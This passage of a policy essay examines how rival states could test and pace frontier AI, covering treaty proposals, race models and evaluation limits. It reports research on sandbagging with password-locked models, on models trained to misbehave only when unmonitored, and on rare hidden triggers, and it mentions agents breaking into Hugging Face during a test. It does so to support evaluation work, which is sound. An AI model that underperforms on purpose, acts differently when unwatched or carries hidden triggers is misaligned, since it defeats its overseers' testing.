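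OpenAI has suggested a different measure, the perplexity of base models. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, the company published this figure for its own models over time and proposed that others do the same to help pace frontier AI development. A base model has learned to predict text but has not had the later training that turns it into a product. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. It has no pass mark and would probably change more smoothly than scores on hard tasks. However, it would miss gains made after the base model was finished, including the reasoning improvements that Bengio and colleagues describe.

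### What the proposals ask for

In Scher and Thiergart's argument, tests are the main evidence that a rival's AI progress is slow. The more detailed proposals mostly give tests a smaller role.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's plan for a coalition led by the United States and China. The plan would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (individual calculations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Some existing models exceeded the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used about 5 × 10^24.

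Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at a fixed limit will become more capable as methods improve. They would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, and verify the restriction through interviews and whistleblowers. The plan depends heavily on this restriction, because if efficiency still rose by a factor of 3 to 6 each year, then within about 2.6 to 4.2 years a run at the lower limit could do what takes 10^24 FLOP now.

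Scher and colleagues also explain why the agreement would have to include more countries than the United States and China. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, close to the lag CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Inspectors who tested only American and Chinese models could correctly report that both countries' progress was slow while a third country approached the frontier. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would work technically if adopted today, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

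MIRI has also drafted a treaty that would let an international agency require tests of models that developers had declared and trained within the treaty's limits. The results would help the agency decide whether to change those limits. Agency officials would run the tests at the agency's facilities or in monitored computing clusters. Member states might learn which tests took place and receive a summary, but they would not get access to one another's models. The agency could release more detail if its head thought this necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction.

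Under this treaty, if models trained within the limit turn out more capable than expected, the agency can lower the limit for everyone without having to prove from a score that a state has cheated. It could act on weaker evidence than an accusation would need, since the change would not single anyone out. But the tests would cover only declared models, and a state would have to trust the agency's summary of a rival's results.

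In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies called for tools of this kind in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), without specifying a design. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Its signatories argue that competition keeps every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no way to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole. The letter's website lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026) gives a higher figure in the title of her article, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

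The letter does not call for a pause, and its signatories disagree about what should follow. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely hard and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. The letter is good evidence that many people building these systems want the option to slow down, but not that they would accept foreign tests of their models.

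A week later, the AI Futures Project proposed a more concrete design, which it calls tentative, in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The plan would require companies to devote, for example, 70% of their compute to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish in full. The government would measure capability with a combined index such as Epoch AI's, ideally including private benchmarks that are harder to game, and then adjust the percentages. Third parties could also test models that companies use only internally. The plan is for American companies, though Lifland and colleagues think similar rules are promising internationally. A government can compel its own companies to open internal models to testers, but it is much harder to compel a rival to do so.

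In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, propose thresholds based on danger rather than speed, marking when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. The government would encourage a company to move resources away from the riskiest work only after the company crossed a threshold. This avoids arguments over whether progress was 5 points or 7, but it gives less warning if capability jumps. They also want to fund verification technology while extending the American lead over China. They see the lead as a source of time and bargaining power, though China would have less reason to agree to slow down while the United States was trying to widen the gap.

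### When looking weak is an advantage

Developers want high scores on most tests, but under an agreement to slow AI progress, a developer and its government both want low scores, or at least scores that rise no faster than the agreement allows. This makes sandbagging a much more serious problem than it is in commercial testing.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied whether testers could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. UK AISI ran the exercise with the research organisation FAR.AI and a collaborator at Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, all based on an open-weight model from Meta. Two of the models sandbagged on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the organisers confirm that these models still had the ability being tested, and each had to score at least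 10 percentage points higher with it on at least one test. The other three models did not sandbag, although the red team could give them odd habits that might arouse suspicion.

A blue team then had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. It correctly identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still judged only two of the five models correctly.

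For an agreement between rivals, the false accusations are as worrying as the failure to detect sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on a single correct answer to a task from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The technique was less useful for proving that a model had been sandbagging, because it sometimes also raised the scores of models that had not been.

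Inspectors could measure how fast a rival is advancing without proving that its models underperform on purpose. They could give every model the same training before scoring it, both at the baseline and at each later test, and compare the results. Training can also raise an honest model's score, but that gain would affect the comparison less because it would be present each time. Inspectors would need the inspected state's permission to train the models.

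Inspectors would also need correct answers to train the model on. The blue team could use up to 16 examples produced by Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than the ones the team was testing. Inspectors testing a rival's best model might have no stronger model to produce answers, and human experts might take days to write one good solution to a very hard task.

Taylor and colleagues warn against reading too much into the technique's success. The exercises involved only one blue team and ten models, including those from an easier trial game. The tests had clear right answers, and models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. But the red team trained its models to deceive, as a dishonest state might, and a state would have far more people and time.

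Newer work deals with models that hide their behaviour without the developer's help. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) studied models that misbehave only when nothing seems to be monitoring them. They tested 13 open-weight models and found none that showed this pattern reliably, so they created it, mostly through instructions. They then trained the models on invented documents that supported a claim in the test that monitoring was off. In one test, Kimi K2.6 acted as a sales assistant that could hide a company's bad practices from a customer. It hid them in 11% of unmonitored conversations before the training and 90% afterwards. Across the main experiments, the difference between monitored and unmonitored behaviour grew by 24 to 68 percentage points.

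The training often damaged the models' reasoning, so Haroen and colleagues had to add another step to limit the damage. They also stress that a larger difference is evidence that a model has been hiding something, but an unchanged difference doesn't show that it has nothing to hide. Most of their experiments concern misbehaviour rather than ability, but a low capability score is also inconclusive. Scher and Thiergart think that, for very advanced systems, it may be impossible to prove that testers have brought out enough of a model's ability.

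Inspectors have a partial check if the model is also available to the public. They can repeat their tests on the public version and see whether it performs about as well as the one they were given. If the public version did much better, the difference would need explaining.

### Models the inspectors never see

A state could also show inspectors a genuine but weaker model and keep its best one secret. According to thezvi, METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic became clear only when the data included internal models. Someone looking only at public releases could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one step up with the Mythos models.

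How far ahead a secret project could get depends largely on how many chips it could hide. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, *Plan A* holds that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. This is plausible while the open projects are advancing quickly, but if they have slowed sharply, a much smaller project could catch up. With efficiency gains of 3 to 6 times a year, the remaining 1% of today's compute could do the work of 9% to 36% of today's total after two years. The covert team would have to find or steal those gains, so these figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

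Scher and Thiergart are less confident that states could find the hidden chips. They consider a project spread over many sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Its power use would not stand out, because around 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Wasil and colleagues list satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence among the methods a state can use without the other's permission. These can reveal suspicious buildings and purchases, but not how capable a model is.

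People inside the project would know more. Scher and Thiergart list spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and formal interviews among the ways to learn about a secret model, and think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Wasil and colleagues suggest protecting and paying people who report violations. They cite the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016, three people who reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money helped bring about a $415 million settlement and received $83 million.

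That programme protects people from their employers, in a country whose government wants them to come forward. An engineer on a secret national project would be reporting on the government, which could block contact with foreign inspectors and punish anyone who attempted it. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, so that employees don't have to approach inspectors themselves. Interviews would still depend on the state making the right people available, and it could keep the team small. But inspectors would learn from a credible report which model to ask for, and the state's refusal to produce it would also be evidence.

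## Whether knowing a rival's capability slows a race or speeds it

Supporters of checking a rival's pace assume that governments become calmer as they learn more about each other. That may be true of a government that finds its rival far behind, since it can be careful without losing its lead, but a government that finds its rival close has a reason to hurry. Game theorists have tried to work out when each effect is stronger.

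### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *x* − *s* builds its AI first, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

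A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, between 0 and 1. If *e* is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster. µ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. For *n* teams, the safety levels are as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

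- If no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses s = µ / (en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x / (en − e + 1).
- If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

The first formula comes from setting the gain from lowering safety equal to the loss. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when se/µ = 1/n. In the third case, the leader can use its lead to take more precautions, but only up to the point where the second team would start cutting its own precautions to overtake it.

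Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2. If neither team knows either capability, both choose complete safety and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/2. The winner's capability averages two thirds of µ, or 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to 1. The lead is smaller than 1 in three quarters of races, and the overall risk is 5/12. The table adds two other cases calculated with the same formulas.

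| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Governments already have some idea of how good their own country's models are, so testing a rival's models moves them roughly from the second column to the third. That raises the risk in the first row and lowers it in the second, where the teams are less hostile and capability matters less. In the third row it makes almost no difference. But going from two teams to five, with *e* and µ unchanged, raises the risk much more than letting two teams see each other's capability.

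Individual races can differ widely from these averages. In the first row, a leader with a capability of 1.5 that knows nothing about its rival chooses a safety level of 0.75, leaving a 25% risk of disaster. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.4, it chooses complete safety and the risk falls to zero. If the rival's capability turns out to be 1.4, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. With two teams, the formulas imply that openness makes the winner safer only if the laggard has less than 1/(1 + *e*) of the leader's capability. This threshold is half the leader's capability when *e* is 1, and two thirds when *e* is 0.5.

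In this model, whether testing helps depends on what the test finds. A government must decide whether to test before it knows the result, and the first row suggests that bitter rivals could be better off not testing. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.

### Adding luck to the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption. They modelled two states competing to build a dangerous new military technology. As before, each state's performance is k = x − s, but now a better performance only improves the odds:

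P(state i wins) = σ(m(k_i − k_j))

Here σ is again the logistic function, and *m* is a parameter that Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6, and 88% when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, and the model becomes the same as Armstrong and colleagues' model.

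More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to be worthwhile. Decisiveness also determines whether public information about capabilities makes a race safer. In a simulation with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information made the race safer than private information when decisiveness (*m*) was below 6, and more dangerous when it was above 6.

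In the model, two kinds of state take big risks: those that know their own capability is low and fear they are behind, and those that know a rival is close. Public information can stop the first kind from gambling by showing them that they have no realistic chance. The second kind respond strongly to the role of luck, because a small advantage over a close rival matters a great deal in a race that depends mostly on performance but very little in one that depends mostly on chance. As luck becomes more important, near-equals quickly become more careful, and the benefit of discouraging weak states outweighs the harm of showing near-equals how close they are.

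Nobody can measure *m* for a real technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states believe a race is decisive when they expect rapid progress or are confident about the technical details. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work and about how long it would take to build. The United States greatly increased its spending and later tested the bomb, even though the physicist Edward Teller feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

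To people who think AI has begun to speed up its own development, AI in 2026 probably looks more like the atomic bomb in 1942 than in 1939. If a small lead lets a country improve its AI faster and so extend its lead, the race is highly decisive, which is when news of a close rival is most dangerous. Even a mistaken belief that AI is speeding up its own development could make governments reckless, because they act on how decisive they think the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress can raise the risk in this way.

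The basic model also leaves out harm that occurs before anyone has won. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, for example. In an extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, so that overall safety is

γ × (winner's safety) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety)

where γ is between 0.5 and 1. The risk rises as γ falls. Each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, and the loser, which tends to be the less careful of the two, contributes more of the danger. In simulations where capabilities were public, this happened at both moderate and high decisiveness. AI seems to fit this version better than the basic one, since several developers are running dangerous models at the same time.

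### Correcting an exaggerated fear

Knowing a rival's capability most clearly slows a race when a government has overestimated that rival. Albert Einstein later told Newsweek that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. The American "missile gap" is a larger example, which Emery-Xu and colleagues use to illustrate the danger of private information.

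In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out intercontinental missiles like sausages. He hoped the United States would think it was hopelessly behind and give up. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, but the United States responded by building faster. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles, compared with its own 40.

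This discovery corrected the estimate but didn't stop the build-up, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of the missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing its true strength. That might have worked in 1957, but by 1961 the United States had a missile programme under way and did not stop when it learned that it was ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a similar case with the atomic bomb, from the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who noted that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

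The missile gap is an imperfect test of their model, which is about states that cut corners on safety to be first with a new technology. The missile figures show how many weapons each side had built. But they do show that a false belief can speed up an arms race and that correcting it later may not slow the race down.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe a case in which accurate news of a rival's progress sped up a race. Before October 1957, President Eisenhower underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and gave the American one a low priority. Then the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which showed the United States that its rival was slightly ahead. Eisenhower accelerated the American programme, and the first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race,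 since its rivals did not know how far it had got.

### What a test adds to a promise

In both models, states choose their precautions once and cannot make deals. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information plays a different role when agreements are possible, because each side can then base its behaviour on what the other does, as rivals would under an agreement to slow down.

A test would not be enough by itself to make such an agreement hold. Suppose that a government would gain 10 units of advantage by breaking an agreement before the next test, and would suffer a penalty *F* if the inspectors caught it. If they have a probability *q* of catching it, breaking the agreement does not pay as long as

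q × F > 10

In the invented example of one country progressing at three times the agreed pace, a test after three months caught it 21% of the time, and a test after six months 64% of the time. The penalty would therefore need to be about 48 units with the three-month test and 16 with the six-month test. Even a perfect test would require a penalty of more than 10 units, so better tests reduce the penalty needed but don't eliminate it.

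The penalty for cheating might simply be that the other side starts racing again. For that to work, each government must believe that the other will run the tests properly and act on the results. If a government would overlook a bad result to avoid a diplomatic crisis, its tests will not deter anyone. And if it would speed up even after a good result, its rival gains nothing by complying. The rival must also know about the tests, because secret tests can inform a government's own plans but can't discourage cheating.

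CAISI's tests of Chinese models come with no promise of American restraint if a model does badly. For now, they provide information without the commitments that could make it calming, which is the situation in the race models.

Rivals could also trade technology for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*'s model of technology competition, a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when coming first is very valuable, it prevents a race only for some sizes of gap. The two sides would therefore need to know roughly how far apart they were to tell whether a deal was possible. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly in this way. Most countries gave up trying to build nuclear weapons and received help with civilian nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it helped that everyone could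 see how far most countries were behind the nuclear powers.

### Slowing down by no more than the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

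Until that last step succeeds, Amodei thinks any slowdown is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If the United States slows down by more than its lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake it. A government therefore needs to measure its lead before slowing down, because otherwise it can't know how much it can slow without being overtaken.

The arithmetic shows how much the measurement matters. If China continues at full speed while the United States advances at a fraction *f* of its normal pace, a lead of *L* months lasts for

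L / (1 − f)

months. With the eight-month lead that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the United States could go at half speed for 16 months before the two countries drew level. If the true lead were six months it would have only 12, and if it were ten months it would have 20. An error of two months in the measurement changes the length of the slowdown by four.

The United States gives up eight months of progress in total, whatever speed it chooses. Amodei writes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but an eight-month lead would not provide that much time, even if the United States used all of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, makes a stronger version of this objection. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and the American lead is far too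 short for that, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

Amodei's condition also assumes that China would keep up its pace if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy techniques that have already worked, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. The article estimates that without this help, they would be about twice as far behind. If an American slowdown to half speed also cut Chinese progress to three quarters of its usual pace, an eight-month lead would last 32 months instead of 16. The three-quarters figure is only an illustration, but it shows that how long a slowdown could last depends on how much China slows too, as well as on the size of the lead.

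A test of released models may not measure the lead correctly. ChinaTalk notes that American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so comparing release dates understates how far ahead the United States is. Capability may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the more important American advantage is computing power, since the United States has about nine times as much for AI as China. He estimates that a leading American company could do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one with equally capable models. The American company could therefore let its lead shrink and later win it back.

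Parrack's argument is plausible as long as China remains short of chips and American companies can keep their models from being stolen. He accepts that the present lead means little if China could copy American models or methods overnight. A government would therefore need to know about chips and security as well as test scores to apply Amodei's rule sensibly. The rule is still useful because it ties the slowdown to something others can check. But it would give both supporters and opponents of a slowdown a reason to dispute the measurement, because a larger estimated lead would strengthen the case for slowing down.

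### How large a lead would be enough

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies Chinese AI, replied to Amodei on ChinaTalk in December 2026. On a trip to Washington, she had spoken with people who wanted a larger lead before slowing down, but when she asked how large it would have to be, nobody had a clear answer. Their policies suggested to her that the larger the lead, the better, and Amodei wrote that democracies should keep theirs "as large as possible".

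Qian argues that perceived threat affects policy more than measured gaps do. Evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models months behind, but Americans keep hearing that China is catching up or winning. She attributes this to beliefs about three inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data) and about commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models, and how widely people use AI.

In her view, these beliefs often come from mistaking resources or ambitions for results. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but a shortage of advanced chips holds back its AI companies. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

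Her conversations in Washington are only anecdotal evidence, but the missing number is a serious problem for Amodei's condition. A government can't tell from a test whether its lead is sufficient if it has never decided how large a lead it needs, and it could always decide to wait for a larger one. President Trump's position shows how a lead can become a reason not to slow down at all. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports him saying that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay ahead, and that "whoever wins AI wins".

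Measurement is still useful if Qian is right. She relies on benchmarks herself to show that fears of China are exaggerated, and a government that did name a sufficient lead would need some way to check whether it had one. A more worrying possibility is that policymakers respond unevenly to the results. Qian thinks that anxiety about losing makes people overreact to evidence that confirms their fear. If so, a report that China is eight months behind might change little, while a report that it is three months behind could cause alarm. Publishing both would then speed up the race on balance, even if both were accurate.

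Speeding up in response to a narrow gap can be rational. If the measured lead fell from eight months to three, the United States could spend only six months at half speed under Amodei's rule, down from 16. American officials might reasonably abandon the slowdown, and companies might shorten their safety tests to get the lead back. China would see from the same result that a burst of effort could put it in front. Each side would then have good reason to expect the other to speed up.

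The United States might also try to widen the gap by holding China back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei favours tighter limits on sales of advanced chips to China and stronger measures against distillation. These could preserve a large American lead for longer, which may reassure Washington. But they are unlikely to reassure Beijing and could increase enmity, which makes a race more dangerous in both models. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times has already described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance.

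An agreement could avoid some of this by limiting what the inspectors report. They could tell both governments whether each country had kept to the agreed pace without saying which was ahead or by how much. MIRI's draft treaty would allow something like this, since member states may receive only a summary of the tests. Limiting the reports would work less well if both countries kept releasing their best models, because each government could then test the other's and estimate the gap for itself.

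## Showing that a model has a stated quality

The quality that Scher and Thiergart describe can be a property of a model or its merit compared with a rival model. The property could be that the model has no dangerous capability or hidden behaviour, or that it tends to follow rules both sides have agreed. Merit matters to a government that wants its country's models to win users and exports. A model's owner wants it to look harmless when a worried government evaluates it, but also wants customers to see it as strong.

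### Why failed attempts prove little

Failed attempts cannot prove that a model lacks a capability, even if the tester has chosen the right task and the right prompt. A model that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt fails *n* independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 shows that, after *n* failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that *p* is below about

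3 / n

A model that fails 300 times in a row could still have a 1% success rate. At that rate, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

Real testers also don't know whether they have the right task and prompt. They can't ask a model to release a pathogen, so they give it safer proxy tasks and draw conclusions from those. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what must be true for failure on these tasks to show that an existing model is not dangerous:

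- The testers have considered every way in which the model could cause serious harm.
- A model that fails the proxy tasks could not succeed at the dangerous task.
- The testers have brought out the model's full capability.

Barnett and Thiergart, both of MIRI, think that testers could perhaps justify these assumptions when the worry is misuse by people. Testers would need to understand the threats as well as the attackers do, which is hard if the attackers work for a state. Testers could also have better access to the model than the attackers. They could train it further and use a version that doesn't refuse requests, while the public gets only monitored access. The assumptions are much harder to justify for an AI system that acts on its own. It might find a route to harm that people have missed, or succeed at the dangerous task without the skills that the proxy tests.

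Testers of an open-weight model have no more access to it than anyone else. Anyone can download the model and train it further, and people may find better methods years after the test. A government can examine a model like DeepSeek's as freely as it wants, but it can't assume that it has more control over the model than the people it worries about have.

Whether a model appears to comply with an agreement can depend on elicitation. If an agreement barred models that can fix more than 60% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, DeepSeek V3.1 would appear to comply, because CAISI measured it at 54.8%. But developers' own scores on this benchmark tended to be higher than independent ones, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI's researchers attributed such differences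 partly to tools, the software around the model and limits on how much text it could process. With more generous settings, V3.1 might have scored above 60%.

Proxy tasks can also mislead. For example, Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower early on, but it might still have been able to help an attacker who already had access to industrial equipment.

A reassuring result also goes out of date. If inspectors test a rival every six months, they need some assurance about the models it will finish in between. They could look for precursor capabilities, which should appear before the dangerous one does. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this approach:

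- The testers have considered every way in which the next models could cause harm.
- The proxy tasks are a good measure of the precursor capabilities.
- A model cannot gain the dangerous capability without first gaining the precursors.
- The testers have fully brought out the precursor capabilities.
- Developers need enough extra computing power to get from the precursors to the dangerous capability that a test will catch the precursors in time.
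- The testers are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms.
- The testers can forecast capability accurately from this information.

Tracking the causes of progress may be feasible if developers report them honestly, but rivals can't count on that. The assumption about computing power is harder to test, because no method exists for predicting whether there will be a gap or how large it will be.

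Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and to halt development if outside experts find the justifications inadequate. No regulator has that power over a rival state, but a government could still state the assumptions behind its own claims. In a claim about biological weapons, for example, it could state that ten specialists with permission to train the model had spent 500 hours on six named tasks and obtained no useful help. This would be narrower than a promise that the model cannot help build a biological weapon, but inspectors could try to refute it.

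### Hidden behaviour and agreed rules

A claim that a model always behaves in a certain way is even harder to test. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) proves that for any finite test, there is a model that answers every test question correctly and every other question wrongly, as long as there are infinitely many questions and at least two possible answers. If the test questions make up a share μ(S) of real use, the model is wrong in the remaining 1 − μ(S), which could be nearly all of it.

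From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engines ran differently during emissions tests, so the cars passed but polluted more on most roads. Fiat reportedly designed engines whose emission controls switched off after 22 minutes, while the German test lasted only 20.

Standard statistical methods give more optimistic results because they assume that the developer built the product independently of the test. Performance on a random sample of questions then predicts performance on the rest. Keeping the questions secret helps make that assumption true, but it doesn't help much against a behaviour with a rare trigger. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a particular string of 12 random letters, testers would have about 95 quadrillion strings to try, which would take roughly 3,000 years at a million a second. They would instead have to examine the model's internal activity or train it further,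 and the auditing games run by UK AISI and its partners showed that those methods can still be unreliable.

States also dispute how to interpret the rules they agree on. *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes shared tests for military AI that experts from the interested states would help write. These tests could measure whether a model tends to recommend escalation in a foreign policy crisis, or whether early-warning software has safeguards against an accidental nuclear launch.

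Suppose a model recommends escalating in 3 of 100 simulated crises, all designed to provoke escalation. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht explains why such a result would not settle much. People who already feared the model would see proof of danger, while others would reply that the testers had pushed it into misbehaving. Leicht is discussing AI policy in general, but rival governments would have even more reason to choose the reading that suited them, so they would need to agree beforehand which scenarios count and how many failures are acceptable.

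### Why buyers need an independent test

Customers have a different problem from inspectors. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods but buyers don't. His best-known example was the used car market, in which a bad car is called a "lemon".

The market for AI models could have the same problem. Suppose a secure model is worth $100 a month to a business and costs $80 to provide, while an insecure one is worth $40 and costs $30. Half the models on sale are secure, but buyers can't tell which, so they will pay at most the average value of $70. Developers of secure models lose money at that price and leave the market. Buyers then realise only insecure models remain and won't pay more than $40. A business that would have paid $90 for a secure model can no longer find one.

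A test that buyers trust would let the secure model sell for between $80 and $100. Governments have an interest in such a test because buyers who can't judge a model's security can still see which country it comes from, and may distrust every model from that country after one bad experience. A government with strong developers would benefit from proving their quality, but could also benefit from publicising a rival's failures.

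Buchsbaum and colleagues point out that buyers may lack the means to judge a product even when they have full access to it. Regulators could have tested Volkswagen's cars on an ordinary road at any time. Similarly, any business can download DeepSeek's models, but few can afford to test them on hundreds of hacking and programming tasks. A public evaluation lets many buyers share the cost of testing.

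### How a developer can look stronger

Once customers act on a score, the developer has a reason to raise it without improving the model. The most direct way is to train on the test questions, which is called contamination. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the questions and would get a share *a* of the others right, its score is

c + (1 − c)a

A model with a true success rate of 50% would score 60% if it had memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. This contamination can be accidental, since developers collect training text from the internet, where copies of public tests circulate.

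A developer can also give its own model better tools or more computing time than it gives a competitor's, or publish only the tests its model wins. If two equally good models took 19 tests, each would come out ahead on about half by luck, and either developer could advertise only those.

These distortions can arise without any intent to deceive. Buchsbaum and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, American schools narrowed their teaching to the subjects in standardised tests. AI developers could similarly come to equate quality with a benchmark score.

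Even alarming results can help sell a model. Leicht argues that evidence of skill at hacking or biology also advertises a model's general ability, and that developers can encourage such findings through the access they give evaluators. So a developer may welcome a test that makes its product look dangerous, as long as the result doesn't lead to restrictions. States have similar concerns about their reputations, and CSIS warns that they may not disclose military systems that perform poorly.

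### Held-out tests

The usual remedy for contamination is a held-out test. Buchsbaum and colleagues describe three ways to prevent a seller from fitting its product to the questions. Testers can write new questions for every product, which is expensive. They can test many products at once and then discard the questions. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, does this, and in 2017 it needed only seven versions for 1.8 million students. Or testers can keep the questions secret and reuse them.

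Tests are easiest to keep secret with open-weight models, because the developer of a closed model receives every question and could store it. In CAISI's comparisons, American companies were therefore in a better position to see the questions than Chinese companies were. A developer could train its next model on stored questions, so testers would need either new questions or an enforceable promise from the company not to do this.

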